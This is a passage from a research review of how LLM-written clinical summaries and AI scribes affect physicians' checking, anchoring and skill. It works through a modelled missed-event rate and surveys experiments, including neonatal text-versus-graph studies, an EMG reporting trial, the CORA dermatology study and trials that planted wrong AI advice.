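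When the readers passed on an added diagnosis, they were following their prompt, which told them to write only from the notes and to keep every "possible" as it stood. Nothing in the notes showed that no clinician had raised the diagnosis. This may explain why the two readers that wrote the most accurate summaries of the original records also passed on the most overcalls. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. These numbers are small, and the added diagnoses mostly used the wording of billing codes, which is not how clinicians write.

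Liu and colleagues also studied what happens when LLM-written text accumulates in a record without any planted error. They inserted LLM-written summaries of earlier notes until these made up as much as half the record, and compared the effect with that of the same amount of copied human text or standard boilerplate. The LLM-written summaries made the final hospital summary slightly worse. When they made up half the record, its accuracy rating was 0.43 to 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with boilerplate or copied snippets. The final summaries also grew longer and contained more claims that were missing from the clinicians' own version. The harm disappeared when an LLM reworded the copied human notes without condensing them, so the cause was the content of the summaries and not their style. The effect was about half as large as the difference between two runs of the same model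 on the same record.

The experiment tested a single step, from one altered record to one summary. If a quarter of the false possibilities remained after each rewriting, only about one in sixteen would remain after two. But a hospital record keeps every report, so by Friday a guess that Thursday's report repeated would appear in it twice, under two dates. Nobody has yet measured whether this repetition makes a model more likely to include the guess in its next report.

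## Why a ready-made summary could replace a physician's own reasoning

An error in a daily clinical report does harm only if the physician fails to notice it. Mrs Berg's physician could have found all four faults by opening the monitor data, the drug chart and the two recordings. There are several explanations for why a physician might not open them, or might open them and still miss the forty minutes of fast breathing. Most come from essays and from older research on people working with automated systems. They usually concern AI scribes, where the physician who checks the note took part in the conversation. The physician reading a daily clinical report was asleep during the night it describes, so missed omissions are a more serious worry, but arguments about the value of writing one's own notes apply less directly.

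### Selection, wording and anchoring

A summary determines which facts the physician sees first, and often which ones they see at all. Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, argue that AI scribes take part in producing medical knowledge because they select and arrange information instead of merely recording it. Clinical notes have always been selective, as Ursin and Salloch acknowledge, but the selection used to be made by someone who knew the patient.

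Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family physicians in the Toronto area who had used scribes. One had discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a woman who had metastatic cancer. Both knew about the cancer, so neither mentioned it, and it was missing from the note. Another physician's patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe listed it as the primary diagnosis. These physicians caught the errors because they had seen the patients themselves, as had the outgoing nurses who rated BT-Nurse.

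Researchers could test how much the selection matters by giving two groups of physicians the same patient data and also giving one group a report that omits an important event. If both groups found the event equally often, selection would be a smaller danger than it seems.

The wording can mislead even when the selection is good. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) reports an example that Goodman, Yi and Morgan gave in the medical journal JAMA. A radiography report mentioned chills and a cough, and an LLM's summary added "fever". That word completes what doctors call an illness script, the typical picture of a disease, and EHRIntelligence notes that it could lead a physician to diagnose pneumonia. Goodman and colleagues also argue that a summary's length, organisation and tone can nudge a decision without any false statement. Mrs Berg's report opens with "Comfortable day", which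 is a nudge of this kind.

Mara Gordon, a family physician, describes a worse case in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026). Her patient had metastatic cancer but did not believe it, and the scribe's note stated as fact that he had been misdiagnosed. To separate the effect of tone from the effect of error, researchers would have to vary the phrasing while keeping the facts the same. If physicians' diagnoses did not change, tone would not be the problem.

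Anchoring affects how the physician examines the data after opening it. *Understanding the AI Wave* (Biro and Salvador, 2025), a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes two mental habits that contribute to it. People struggle to think past an obvious solution, so a plausible diagnosis from an AI model can keep a physician from considering rarer ones. They also examine information less critically when it agrees with what they already suspect. Mrs Berg's physician, who already suspects too little fluid, opens the charts, sees that she ate only half her supper, takes this as support and stops looking.

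If physicians anchor on the report, those who see the data before the report should consider more diagnoses than those who read the report first. If the order makes no difference, any harm must come from the report's content and not from reading it first.

### The cost of checking

A physician can catch many of these errors by checking, but checking uses the time the report should save. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a physician with twenty patients would spend an hour and a half checking every morning. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes by 164 emergency clinicians who worked both with and without AI drafts. Their median active editing time was 19.2 minutes with a draft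 and 18.4 without, not a significant difference. Notes were ready hours earlier with a draft, but only because the clinicians started them sooner.

Biro and Salvador point out that hospitals introduce these tools to lighten clinicians' mental load, but clinicians may have to review the output less carefully to get that benefit. Reliability makes the problem worse, because people who rarely find an error gradually stop looking for one. A physician who has found nothing wrong in nineteen reports has a sensible reason to spend the next five minutes with a patient instead of checking the twentieth.

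Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in the BMJ paper *Clinician in the loop*, call it a fragile assumption that clinicians can both care for patients and reliably correct complex AI systems. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) reach a similar view in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. Both papers offer arguments rather than measurements, and there is evidence that review works when it happens. In one study cited in *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

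How often clinicians check the notes is harder to establish. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports editing data for 960 notes from the University of California, Davis, pilot described in the previous section. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Many of the untouched notes probably needed no correction, since the physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they formally rated, so they aren't clear evidence of careless signing. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

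A daily clinical report leaves even less evidence that a physician checked it, since the physician doesn't have to edit or sign anything. Researchers would need the hospital's access logs to see whether the physician opened the monitor data. If lack of time is the main obstacle, physicians should check more often when a source link opens the right chart in one click, or when they have fewer patients. If they still rarely check under both conditions, misplaced trust is the more likely cause.

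### Writing as part of thinking

Another explanation is that physicians do some of their reasoning by writing notes, and a ready-made summary removes that work. Voigt (2026), a medical student at Columbia University, makes the fullest case for this in *The AI scribe and the disappearing hand*. Voigt argues that a physician who composes a note discovers what she thinks as she reconstructs the encounter, decides what mattered and chooses what to leave out. Reviewing a draft is a different mental act, because someone or something else has already reconstructed the encounter, and a polished text "invites assent rather than deliberation".

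Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, similarly describe the clinical note as a tool for reasoning, since clinicians form and test hypotheses as they write. They leave open whether delegating the note harms that process, but they mention one warning sign. Experts judged that about one in six pre-anaesthesia assessments written by a system that drafts clinical documents would negatively affect decisions.

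One physician in Huang and colleagues' study said that she knows which questions to ask a patient with a fever and a runny nose. But while typing, she sometimes noticed that her note looked short and realised that she had forgotten a whole group of them. With a scribe she lost that check, and patients could leave before she noticed what she had missed.

Five of the 17 physicians also remembered their patients less well. One possible cause is what psychologists call the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. In BJGP Life's *AI scribes, memory and the future of general practice*, a GP gives a simpler explanation, that doctors stop trying to remember once they know the software will do it.

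Spencer Dorn, a professor of medicine, offers a good reply in The Medical Republic's *Does using AI change how doctors think?* He accepts that writing helps him think, but points out that electronic records had already made many notes bloated and nearly incomprehensible, and that physicians did not write notes at all until the early 1900s. On Substack, jamesstein18's *AI Scribes, Efficiency, and Professional Meaning* adds that senior physicians in teaching hospitals have edited notes drafted by trainees for decades. If editing ruined clinical judgment, we would expect those physicians to have lost theirs. The comparison is imperfect because a trainee who drafts a note has examined the patient and thought about the case, and the senior physician can question the trainee about it.

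Clinicians' edits to AI drafts also suggest that they still do some reasoning. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Of the 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Only 7.2% involved swaps between lay and medical terms. One clinician changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", and another changed "due to" to "likely due to". Someone who accepted the draft passively would not make these changes. But the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't show how many other notes clinicians signed without much thought.

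For daily clinical reports, this argument applies first to the nurse. Mrs Berg's physician never wrote the summary of the night, so the software doesn't replace any of the physician's writing. The night nurse, however, might have connected the aching shoulder with the tight belly while writing a note. If software drafts that note as well, nobody pieces together the night's events in their own words. The physician loses practice in building a picture of the patient from charts and conversations. That practice may train judgment just as writing does, but studies of scribes can't show whether it does. A direct test would have some clinicians build the summary from the data and others review a finished one, then question both groups about the patient without the data or the summary in front of them.

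Trainees have more to lose because they are still learning clinical reasoning. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* describes writing notes as a productive struggle through which they develop this skill. It recommends that trainees start using scribes only after showing they can document a case independently, to avoid "never-skilling", or failing to acquire the skill in the first place.

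### The case for relief from clerical work

Dorn, discussing an essay by the emergency physician Helen Ouyang, writes that scribes turn physicians from authors into editors. Biro and Salvador describe a shift from decision-maker to "AI reviewer". By contrast, Ursin and Salloch argue that much of the lost work was never reasoning. They write that typing is not the same as thinking, and that a physician with less clerical work may have more attention for diagnosis and listening. They would worry only if physicians also stopped synthesising information, forming provisional assessments and noticing gaps in what they know.

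Physicians who use scribes often support this view. Gordon says her scribe lets her look at the patient instead of the screen. In Huang and colleagues' study, 12 of the 17 physicians reported a lighter mental load and 10 said they could listen more actively. One said that with fewer distractions she could see signs such as rapid breathing, or a patient guarding part of the body, without having to ask. This is also the best argument for Mrs Berg's report. If it saves her physician ten minutes and the physician spends them at her bedside, the physician may see that she is short of breath and protecting her belly, and so discover the problem that the report left out.

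It is uncertain whether physicians will spend the time that way. Voigt argues that heavy workloads fragmented their attention, so a better tool will not restore it. Gordon, who likes her scribe, worries that health systems will use the saved time to squeeze in more patients. Better records also may not lead to better decisions. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* reports on a study of notes for 20,302 adults in primary care. The AI-written notes contained more neuropsychiatric symptoms on average, yet clinicians who used scribes were less likely to diagnose depression or intervene. Perhaps they thought less about what the software had recorded, or perhaps the scribes recorded mild symptoms that a clinician would reasonably leave untreated. The argument for relief needs evidence that physicians with reports spend more time with patients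 and, during that time, discover things they would otherwise have missed.

### A simple model of missed events

In a small model, over-reliance and deskilling have different effects. The report omits a share *o* of the important events. The physician opens the data with probability *v*, and then finds each omitted event with probability *d*.

> Share of events missed = o × (1 − v × d)

Over-reliance lowers *v* immediately, while deskilling lowers *d* over time. This example sets *o* to 0.543 because the best system in Shukla and colleagues' benchmark had an event recall of 45.7%, meaning it missed 54.3% of events. The values of *v* and *d* are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for daily clinical reports.

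| Situation | v | d | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report, physician reads all the data | – | 0.7 | 30% |
| Report, physician usually opens the data | 0.9 | 0.7 | 20% |
| Report, physician rarely opens the data | 0.2 | 0.7 | 47% |
| Report, physician usually opens the data, faded skill | 0.9 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Report, physician rarely opens the data, faded skill | 0.2 | 0.5 | 49% |
| No report, physician reads all the data, faded skill | – | 0.5 | 50% |

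The same report can therefore help or harm, depending on how often the physician opens the data. With *d* at 0.7, the break-even point is a *v* of about 0.64, so a physician who opens the data on at least two mornings in three does better with the report than by reading everything without it.

Deskilling is harder to detect. If *d* falls to 0.5, a physician who usually checks the data misses 30% of events, which cancels the report's original benefit. But without the report, the same physician would now miss 50%, so a hospital that compared its current staff with and without the software would conclude that the software had become more valuable. Among physicians who rarely open the data, the loss of skill hardly shows, because the share of events missed rises only from 47% to 49%. Sturmberg and Martin (2026), in *Knowledge Engine, Wisdom System*, describe deskilling as gradual and silent,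 and warn that clinicians whose judgment has faded catch fewer AI errors. They compare these clinicians to pilots who relied too heavily on autopilot and flew worse when it failed.

The model makes the report look better than it is in some ways. It assumes that the physician notices every event the report mentions, but a tired reader can skim past a rising heart rate. It also assumes that *v* and *d* don't depend on what the report contains. But physicians are more likely to open the data when a report looks worrying, and an omission makes it look less worrying. Anchoring could then lower *d* for those who do open the data.

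In other ways the model overstates the harm of relying on a report. Few physicians read all the data every morning, and one who read them only half the time and had no report would miss 65% of events. Newer software may also omit less. If a report left out only 20% of events, a physician who opened the data one morning in five would miss 17%, fewer than a diligent reader of the poorer report. Once *o* drops below 30%, a physician who reads only the report misses fewer events than a skilled physician working without it.

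Hospitals could measure *v* from access logs, ideally over many months, because physicians may check less as they come to trust the reports. They could measure *d* by testing physicians on raw data, without a report, before and after the reports are introduced. If *v* stayed above the break-even point and *d* did not fall, there would be much less reason to fear that reports replace reasoning.

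## Experiments on decisions made from summaries of patient data

The model above is based on the assumption that a physician who learns of an event will act on it sensibly. To test whether a written summary leads to better decisions than the data themselves, researchers can give clinicians the same cases in different forms and score their decisions. The most direct experiments of this kind are old and come from neonatal intensive care. Two newer studies used LLM-written text, one about real patients' nerve and muscle tests and the other about invented wearable data. None of the studies included spoken notes, so this evidence applies only to the part of a report like Mrs Berg's that is based on sensor data.

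### Graphs and text in neonatal intensive care

The earliest experiment, in 2005, preceded BabyTalk, the research project that later produced BT-Nurse. Forty neonatal staff took part, eight from each of five groups: junior, intermediate and senior nurses, and junior and senior doctors. Each case covered about 40 minutes of a real baby's record. Participants viewed it on a computer screen and ticked the actions they thought appropriate on a list of 18, which included doing nothing. They saw half of the cases as trend graphs of heart rate, blood pressure and other measurements, much as on a ward monitor. They saw the other half as text that two experts had written from the same kind of data, describing the changes without interpreting them.

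Staff chose more of the appropriate actions when they read the text, and they took about as long with either format. But no ward could have adopted the method, because some of the texts took several hours to write, as Reiter, Gatt and colleagues report in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*.

BabyTalk's answer was BT-45, the prototype that wrote "The baby had bruised skin". To test it, van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2010), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, recruited 35 staff from the Edinburgh unit, including all of its junior and senior doctors. They prepared 24 new cases of about 45 minutes each. Every participant saw eight cases as graphs, eight as human text and eight as BT-45 text, and the researchers rotated the formats so that each case appeared in all three. Participants had three minutes per case. Nobody told them that a computer had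 written some of the texts, and none of them seems to have guessed. The researchers scored each case as follows:

> Score = share of the appropriate actions chosen − share of the inappropriate actions chosen

For example, someone who ticked one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. The average scores were:

| Staff | Graphs | Human text | Computer text |
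|---|---|---|---|
| Junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The comparison of all three formats narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). Human text did beat graphs in a direct comparison, and it beat both other formats when the researchers analyzed the results by case instead of by participant. Together with the 2005 result, this makes the advantage of human text fairly convincing, although 12 of the 35 participants had also taken part in the earlier experiment. The advantage is modest, since 0.06 points amounts to about one more correct choice in every four cases that each have four appropriate actions.

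The design may have favoured the human texts. The three clinicians who wrote them had also decided which actions counted as appropriate, so the details they chose to mention could have pointed readers towards those actions. Staff reading the graphs also benefited from the clinicians' selection, because the researchers marked events on the graphs, such as a change of oxygen setting, only if the human texts mentioned them. Staff wouldn't have that help on a ward.

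Computer text and graphs scored almost the same. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe the text as "at least as good" as the graphs, which is a little too strong. With 35 participants, a difference of a few hundredths of a point in either direction could easily go undetected, and the advantage of the human text was only six hundredths. Still, the result was respectable for a first prototype, because the staff used graphs every day and had never worked with BT-45.

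### What BT-45's text lacked

Reiter and colleagues went back to find out why the computer's text had done worse than the clinicians'. The two kinds of text often mentioned different events, but the amount of overlap didn't predict how far apart their scores would be. The kind of case did. The researchers had built each case around one main action, and the scores by action were:

| Main action | Human text | Computer text |
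|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Adjust breathing support (CPAP) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Remove the breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Clear the airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The computer averaged lower than the clinicians overall only because of the top three rows. Across the other five, its average was slightly higher than theirs (0.34 against 0.30).

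The largest gap arose because BT-45 gave little weight to readings it classed as artefacts. This is usually sensible, since artefacts only distract the reader, but when the sensor itself needs attention, the false readings are what matter. BT-45 left most of them out, so staff who had only its text couldn't know that anything was wrong with the equipment. Of all the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how badly an omission affects a reader who doesn't look at the data. It rests on only three cases, but the score fell by almost two thirds.

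The same filter made some texts confusing. In one, the baby's blood oxygen "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and shortly afterwards "suddenly decreased to 9.3". The reading had risen to about 19 in between, but BT-45 had correctly classified that value as an artefact and left it out. Participants complained that the sequence made no sense. Readers can notice this kind of omission because the remaining sentences contradict each other, but Mrs Berg's report contains no such contradiction.

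In the temperature cases, BT-45 did poorly because it described each sensor separately. A baby's core and toe temperatures are more informative together, and the clinicians nearly always put them in the same paragraph. One of their texts reads "He is warm centrally but T2 drifts down", where T2 is the toe sensor. BT-45 gave the core temperature and the starting toe temperature in one paragraph and the fall in the next. It was also worse at detecting changes that lasted minutes than changes that lasted seconds, and temperature changes slowly.

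For a daily report, the "no action" cases may matter most, because many patients have an uneventful night. BT-45 could list events but was poor at describing 45 minutes as a whole, so a reader had trouble seeing that no action was needed. It could also give the wrong time for an event. If nurses had tried three times to insert a line, starting at 13:53 and succeeding at 14:08, BT-45 would have reported a successful insertion at 13:53.

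Andy McKinlay and Chris McVittie, specialists in the analysis of language, compared the texts and found that the clinicians linked related events into a whole much better. An LLM would probably close part of this gap, but more fluent prose would not have restored the missing artefacts. In the dementia benchmark, too, good prose did not indicate completeness.

### The format that staff preferred

In the 2005 experiment, most participants said they preferred the graphs, although they had made better choices with the text. The 2010 experiment can't confirm this because the researchers did not formally ask for preferences. They only noted remarks that participants volunteered, including several that some of the computer's descriptions were "awkward" or "inconsistent".

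Staff may have preferred that display because it was familiar, or because they felt safer with one that seemed to hide nothing. A hospital that had chosen between the two formats by staff survey would have picked the one that led to worse decisions. Similarly, physicians' liking for daily clinical reports is not evidence that they make better decisions with them.

The best format also depends on the reader and the information. Ehud Reiter, one of BabyTalk's computer scientists, argues in *Text or graphics* (2016) that words are better for abstract matters such as causes and doubts about data quality, while pictures are better for locating one part of a complex display. He also says experts often read complicated graphics better than novices do. In the 2010 experiment, junior nurses gained most from the human-written text, which fits his view, but the differences between staff groups were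 small enough to be due to chance.

Nobody in either experiment saw text and graphs together. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggested adding computer-generated text to the graphs, and said the value of having both still needed testing. Clinicians in the two newer studies had both.

### AI drafts of nerve and muscle test reports

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles. A physician interprets the measurements, along with those from tests of how well the nerves conduct signals, in a short report. Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, tested AI drafts of these reports in a randomised trial with 200 patients at a hospital in Haifa. For 100 patients, a physician wrote the report in the usual way. For the other 100, several cooperating LLMs drafted it from the measurements, the patient's history and a textbook, and a physician revised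 the draft. The same three physicians, with almost 17 years' experience on average, switched between the two methods from day to day.

Three other specialists graded the reports without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each report on how many of the findings it contained and on its diagnosis. The diagnosis score started at 0, and the graders could deduct up to five points. They deducted all five for confusing a normal test with an abnormal one, and about one for a smaller mistake, such as failing to say where the problem was. The researchers then converted both scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them.

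| | AI draft alone | Physician with draft | Physician alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Agreement between graders (kappa) | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Words per report | 205 | 93 | 77 |
| Recommendations per report | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The drafts didn't improve the physicians' reports, but there was little room for improvement above 0.94. They also did no measurable harm, even though they were much worse than the physicians' own work. If the physicians had simply accepted them, the scores would have dropped. Instead, they cut more than half of the words and most of the recommendations, some of which were generic, such as a weight-loss programme for every patient with a body mass index over 30.

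In its worst drafts, the AI called five abnormal tests normal and two normal tests abnormal. Judging by the published figures, the physicians appear to have corrected all seven mistakes. Any such error left in a finished report should have lowered its score by five points. The 100 finished reports lost only 0.24 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44, which is too small for even one report to have lost five points.

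Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Here it describes how far the three graders agreed on the scores, not how far physicians agreed on a patient's diagnosis. Gorenshtein and colleagues attribute the low figure for the AI drafts to inconsistency in the drafts, but it may instead be harder to grade a long report that is partly right. Agreement remained somewhat lower after a physician had revised the draft, so the edited reports may have kept some of what made the drafts hard to grade consistently. The difference in kappa doesn't show that the draft made the physicians' readings less reliable.

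The physicians' opinions again differed from their results. In a survey at the end, three respondents gave the tool an average of 4.0 out of 5 for improving the quality of their reports, but the blinded graders found no such improvement. The respondents gave it only 1.7 for both reducing their workload and ease of use, and blamed an awkward interface that was separate from their reporting software. Averages from so few people are weak evidence.

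This is good evidence that experienced specialists can resist a poor draft when they have the measurements in front of them and interpreting those measurements is their job, but it is weaker evidence about daily clinical reports. Mrs Berg's physician has to read about the whole patient, not one test, and may never open the monitor data. The drafts were also bad enough to keep a reader alert. They came from a model of the GPT-4o class, which is several generations old, and a current model would probably write better ones. Better drafts could improve the final report, or they could give physicians less reason to check. A trial with three physicians, all senior, can't show which effect would be larger.

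### A year of wearable data

In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to reading a summary of sensor data. Sixteen health professionals who worked in heart rehabilitation and exercise counselling each reviewed the cases of six invented people at risk of heart disease. Each case had a year of synthetic data on physical activity, sitting time, blood pressure and sleep. Three cases were shown as charts only, while the other three also had an LLM-written summary with each chart and another of all the data. After five to seven minutes with each case, the participant adjusted a draft exercise plan.

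The measured differences were small. On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, participants averaged 24.5 with the summaries and 27.4 without, a difference that was not significant. Both scores are low, so there was little workload to reduce. Confidence in the finished plan averaged 4.38 out of 5 with summaries and 4.27 without. The researchers did not grade the plans, so the study can't show whether the summaries improved them.

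The interviews were much more favourable. Fifteen of the 16 participants found the summaries useful for coping with so much data, and six said the summaries saved time or effort. But nobody compared how long the cases took with and without a summary, and the sessions had no strict time limit, so the claim that summaries are faster is based on the participants' impressions. The neonatal experiments did record times, and found no difference in speed between text and graphs. However, they compared one format with another, and a summary can probably save more time on a year of data than on 45 minutes of data.

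The summaries also changed the order in which people worked. Many participants read the summary first and then looked for the charts that would confirm it. One was glad to avoid "making a summary in my head". Another said that after reading the summary "my eyes would be more focused on confirming it", which would leave more time for the patient. Pakianathan and colleagues call the summaries anchors for exploration, mostly as praise, because they direct attention to what seems important in a mass of data.

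But this is also how harmful anchoring would begin. A physician who opened the charts only to confirm each line of Mrs Berg's report would find that the average breathing rate was 18. She would miss the forty minutes unless she looked at the whole curve as well as that figure. The study didn't test this, because the researchers had no list of events for participants to find.

Participants rated their trust in the summaries at 4.27 out of 5, and those who trusted a summary more tended to be more confident in their plan (a correlation of 0.46). The researchers take this as a sign that reliance grew with trust. That may be right, but the same correlation would appear if some participants tended to give high ratings on every question. The study also can't show whether the trust was deserved in any particular case.

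Several participants raised the danger of over-reliance themselves. One warned against trusting a recommendation "a hundred percent and not thinking about it". Another feared that the software would make sports scientists "a little bit lazier". The same participant said they might skip the raw data altogether when using the study's second tool, a chat interface that answered questions about the data and drew charts on request.

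Others worried less because they could interpret the data without help. One said that the summaries made little difference to her own reading but would be very useful to a doctor who found such charts difficult. Such a doctor would also be the least able to catch a summary's mistakes. All 16 participants were young (23 to 42) and did well on a short test of chart reading, so the study provides little evidence about less practised readers.

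After the study, the researchers generated 35 new summaries with the same model, settings and data, and compared 184 averages in them with the true values. The figures were off by 3.96% on average, but half of them were off by less than 0.5%. Blood pressure and sleep duration were almost exact. Minutes of moderate and vigorous activity, which mattered most for an exercise plan, were off by more than 10% on average. The typical error for these was only 2 or 3%, so a few large mistakes must have raised the average. A summary could show a patient who did 155 minutes of moderate activity a week as having done 139, below the 150 that the World Health Organization recommends.

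A check of averages also can't detect every false statement. During the study, one participant noticed that a summary had assigned a person a stage of hypertension although the blood pressure readings were outside its cut-off points. The check could miss such an error because the label can be wrong even when every number in the sentence is correct. It did not count omissions either. The participant who found the error had the chart next to the summary, and another asked for source links like those in MIND.

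### What short experiments on prepared cases cannot show

In all of these studies, the researchers fixed or strongly influenced *v*, the model's probability that a physician opens the data. Staff who read BT-45's text had no graphs to open. The EMG physicians had to work with the measurements because they were responsible for interpreting them, and the wearable study put the charts on the same screen as the summary. On a ward, opening the data means leaving the report, finding another screen and giving up time with the next patient. The experiments didn't reproduce those conditions, so they can't predict how often a physician on a ward will open the data.

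These studies also cannot show how checking changes with experience. The neonatal participants finished their three sessions within ten days, the wearable study took about 75 minutes per person, and the EMG trial lasted a month. Someone trying a new tool while researchers watch will probably check it more carefully than someone reading their four-hundredth report. None of the studies tested the clinicians' unaided skill before and after, and all were too short for much skill to fade anyway.

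Prepared cases also change what the reader expects. In 21 of the 24 neonatal cases, the baby's record led up to an action staff had taken on the ward, so participants had good reason to look for a problem. They also couldn't examine the baby. A physician on a morning round has less reason to expect trouble, but may notice something at the bedside that the report left out.

Serious faults may also be too rare to show up in a small experiment. If one report in a hundred left out something that should change the patient's treatment, a physician with twenty patients would see such a report about once every five days. The 35 participants in the 2010 experiment read 280 computer texts between them. At that rate, about three of the texts would have such an omission, far too few to measure how often readers notice. To study how physicians respond to faulty reports, researchers therefore have to plant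 the faults themselves.

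## Experiments on physicians given wrong AI advice

In these experiments, physicians answer medical questions while seeing an AI system's answers, and the researchers know which of those answers are wrong. None of the systems wrote daily clinical reports. The results apply most directly to the two causes that Mrs Berg's report suggested for her rising heart rate, because a physician can accept or reject such suggestions. They are less informative about her fast breathing and aching shoulder, which the report never mentioned.

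### The CORA study

CORA is a question-answering system from the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg. It searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and an LLM then chooses an answer and cites the passages it used. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested it with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

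For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone. The physician then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and marked whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, the physician kept or changed the original answer. The study invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% (521 of 736) to 82.6% (608 of 736). They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. Some of the gain may have come from thinking again, because the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without CORA.

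An overall gain can hide harmful changes, so Chanda and colleagues also calculated two measures of reliance. Each counts only decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's answer was correct, but not both:

> Adopting correct advice = wrong first answers changed to CORA's correct answer ÷ all wrong first answers where CORA was correct = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%
>
> Resisting wrong advice = correct first answers kept ÷ all correct first answers where CORA was wrong = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

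A physician who always followed CORA would score 100% on adopting and 0% on resisting. One who switched at random would have two scores that add up to about 100%. These add up to 129%, so the physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA was wrong. (Judging by the published counts, the other six harmful changes came when CORA had agreed with the physician's correct answer, so deference can't explain them.)

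### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

Both measures changed a great deal with the physician's opinion of the cited passages:

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer almost always resisted it. When they thought a passage supported it, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can seem to support a wrong answer if it is about the right disease or drug but lacks the fact that settles the question. Chanda and colleagues think such passages may be more dangerous than no citation, because they make the answer look verifiable.

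The sample was small, so the difference could be much smaller or larger than 57 points. The 95% confidence interval for resistance runs from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it. Even a larger sample would not show whether citations cause the deference, because the researchers observed whether physicians saw support in a passage rather than assigning it. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely both to see support and to switch, and some of the wrong answers may have been more plausible than others. To test causation, researchers would have to randomly attach supporting, merely related and contradictory passages to the same answers, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

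The physicians also had good reason to trust a supportive passage. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought the passage supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But a supportive passage was misleading when CORA was wrong, which is when the physicians' own judgment mattered most.

Source links in a daily clinical report could similarly mislead physicians. A physician who follows one may feel that she has checked Mrs Berg's breathing when she has checked only one sentence of the report.

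### Trials that planted errors

CORA's errors were unplanned, but other researchers have inserted errors deliberately so that they could randomly assign which physicians saw them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. The recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for half of the physicians, and no errors for the other half.

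Blinded graders scored the physicians' diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the loss in those cases would average about 28 points if the other three were unaffected. This estimate includes physicians who never looked at the advice; about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

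The trial compared flawed AI advice with correct AI advice and had no group without AI, so it shows that errors in the advice do harm, but not whether these physicians would have done better without the software. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Physicians had a generous amount of time, more than 12 minutes per case. The registry entry on MedPath lists time pressure and fatigue late in a long shift among the factors that can worsen automation bias, and a physician reading twenty reports before a morning round is likely to face at least one of them.

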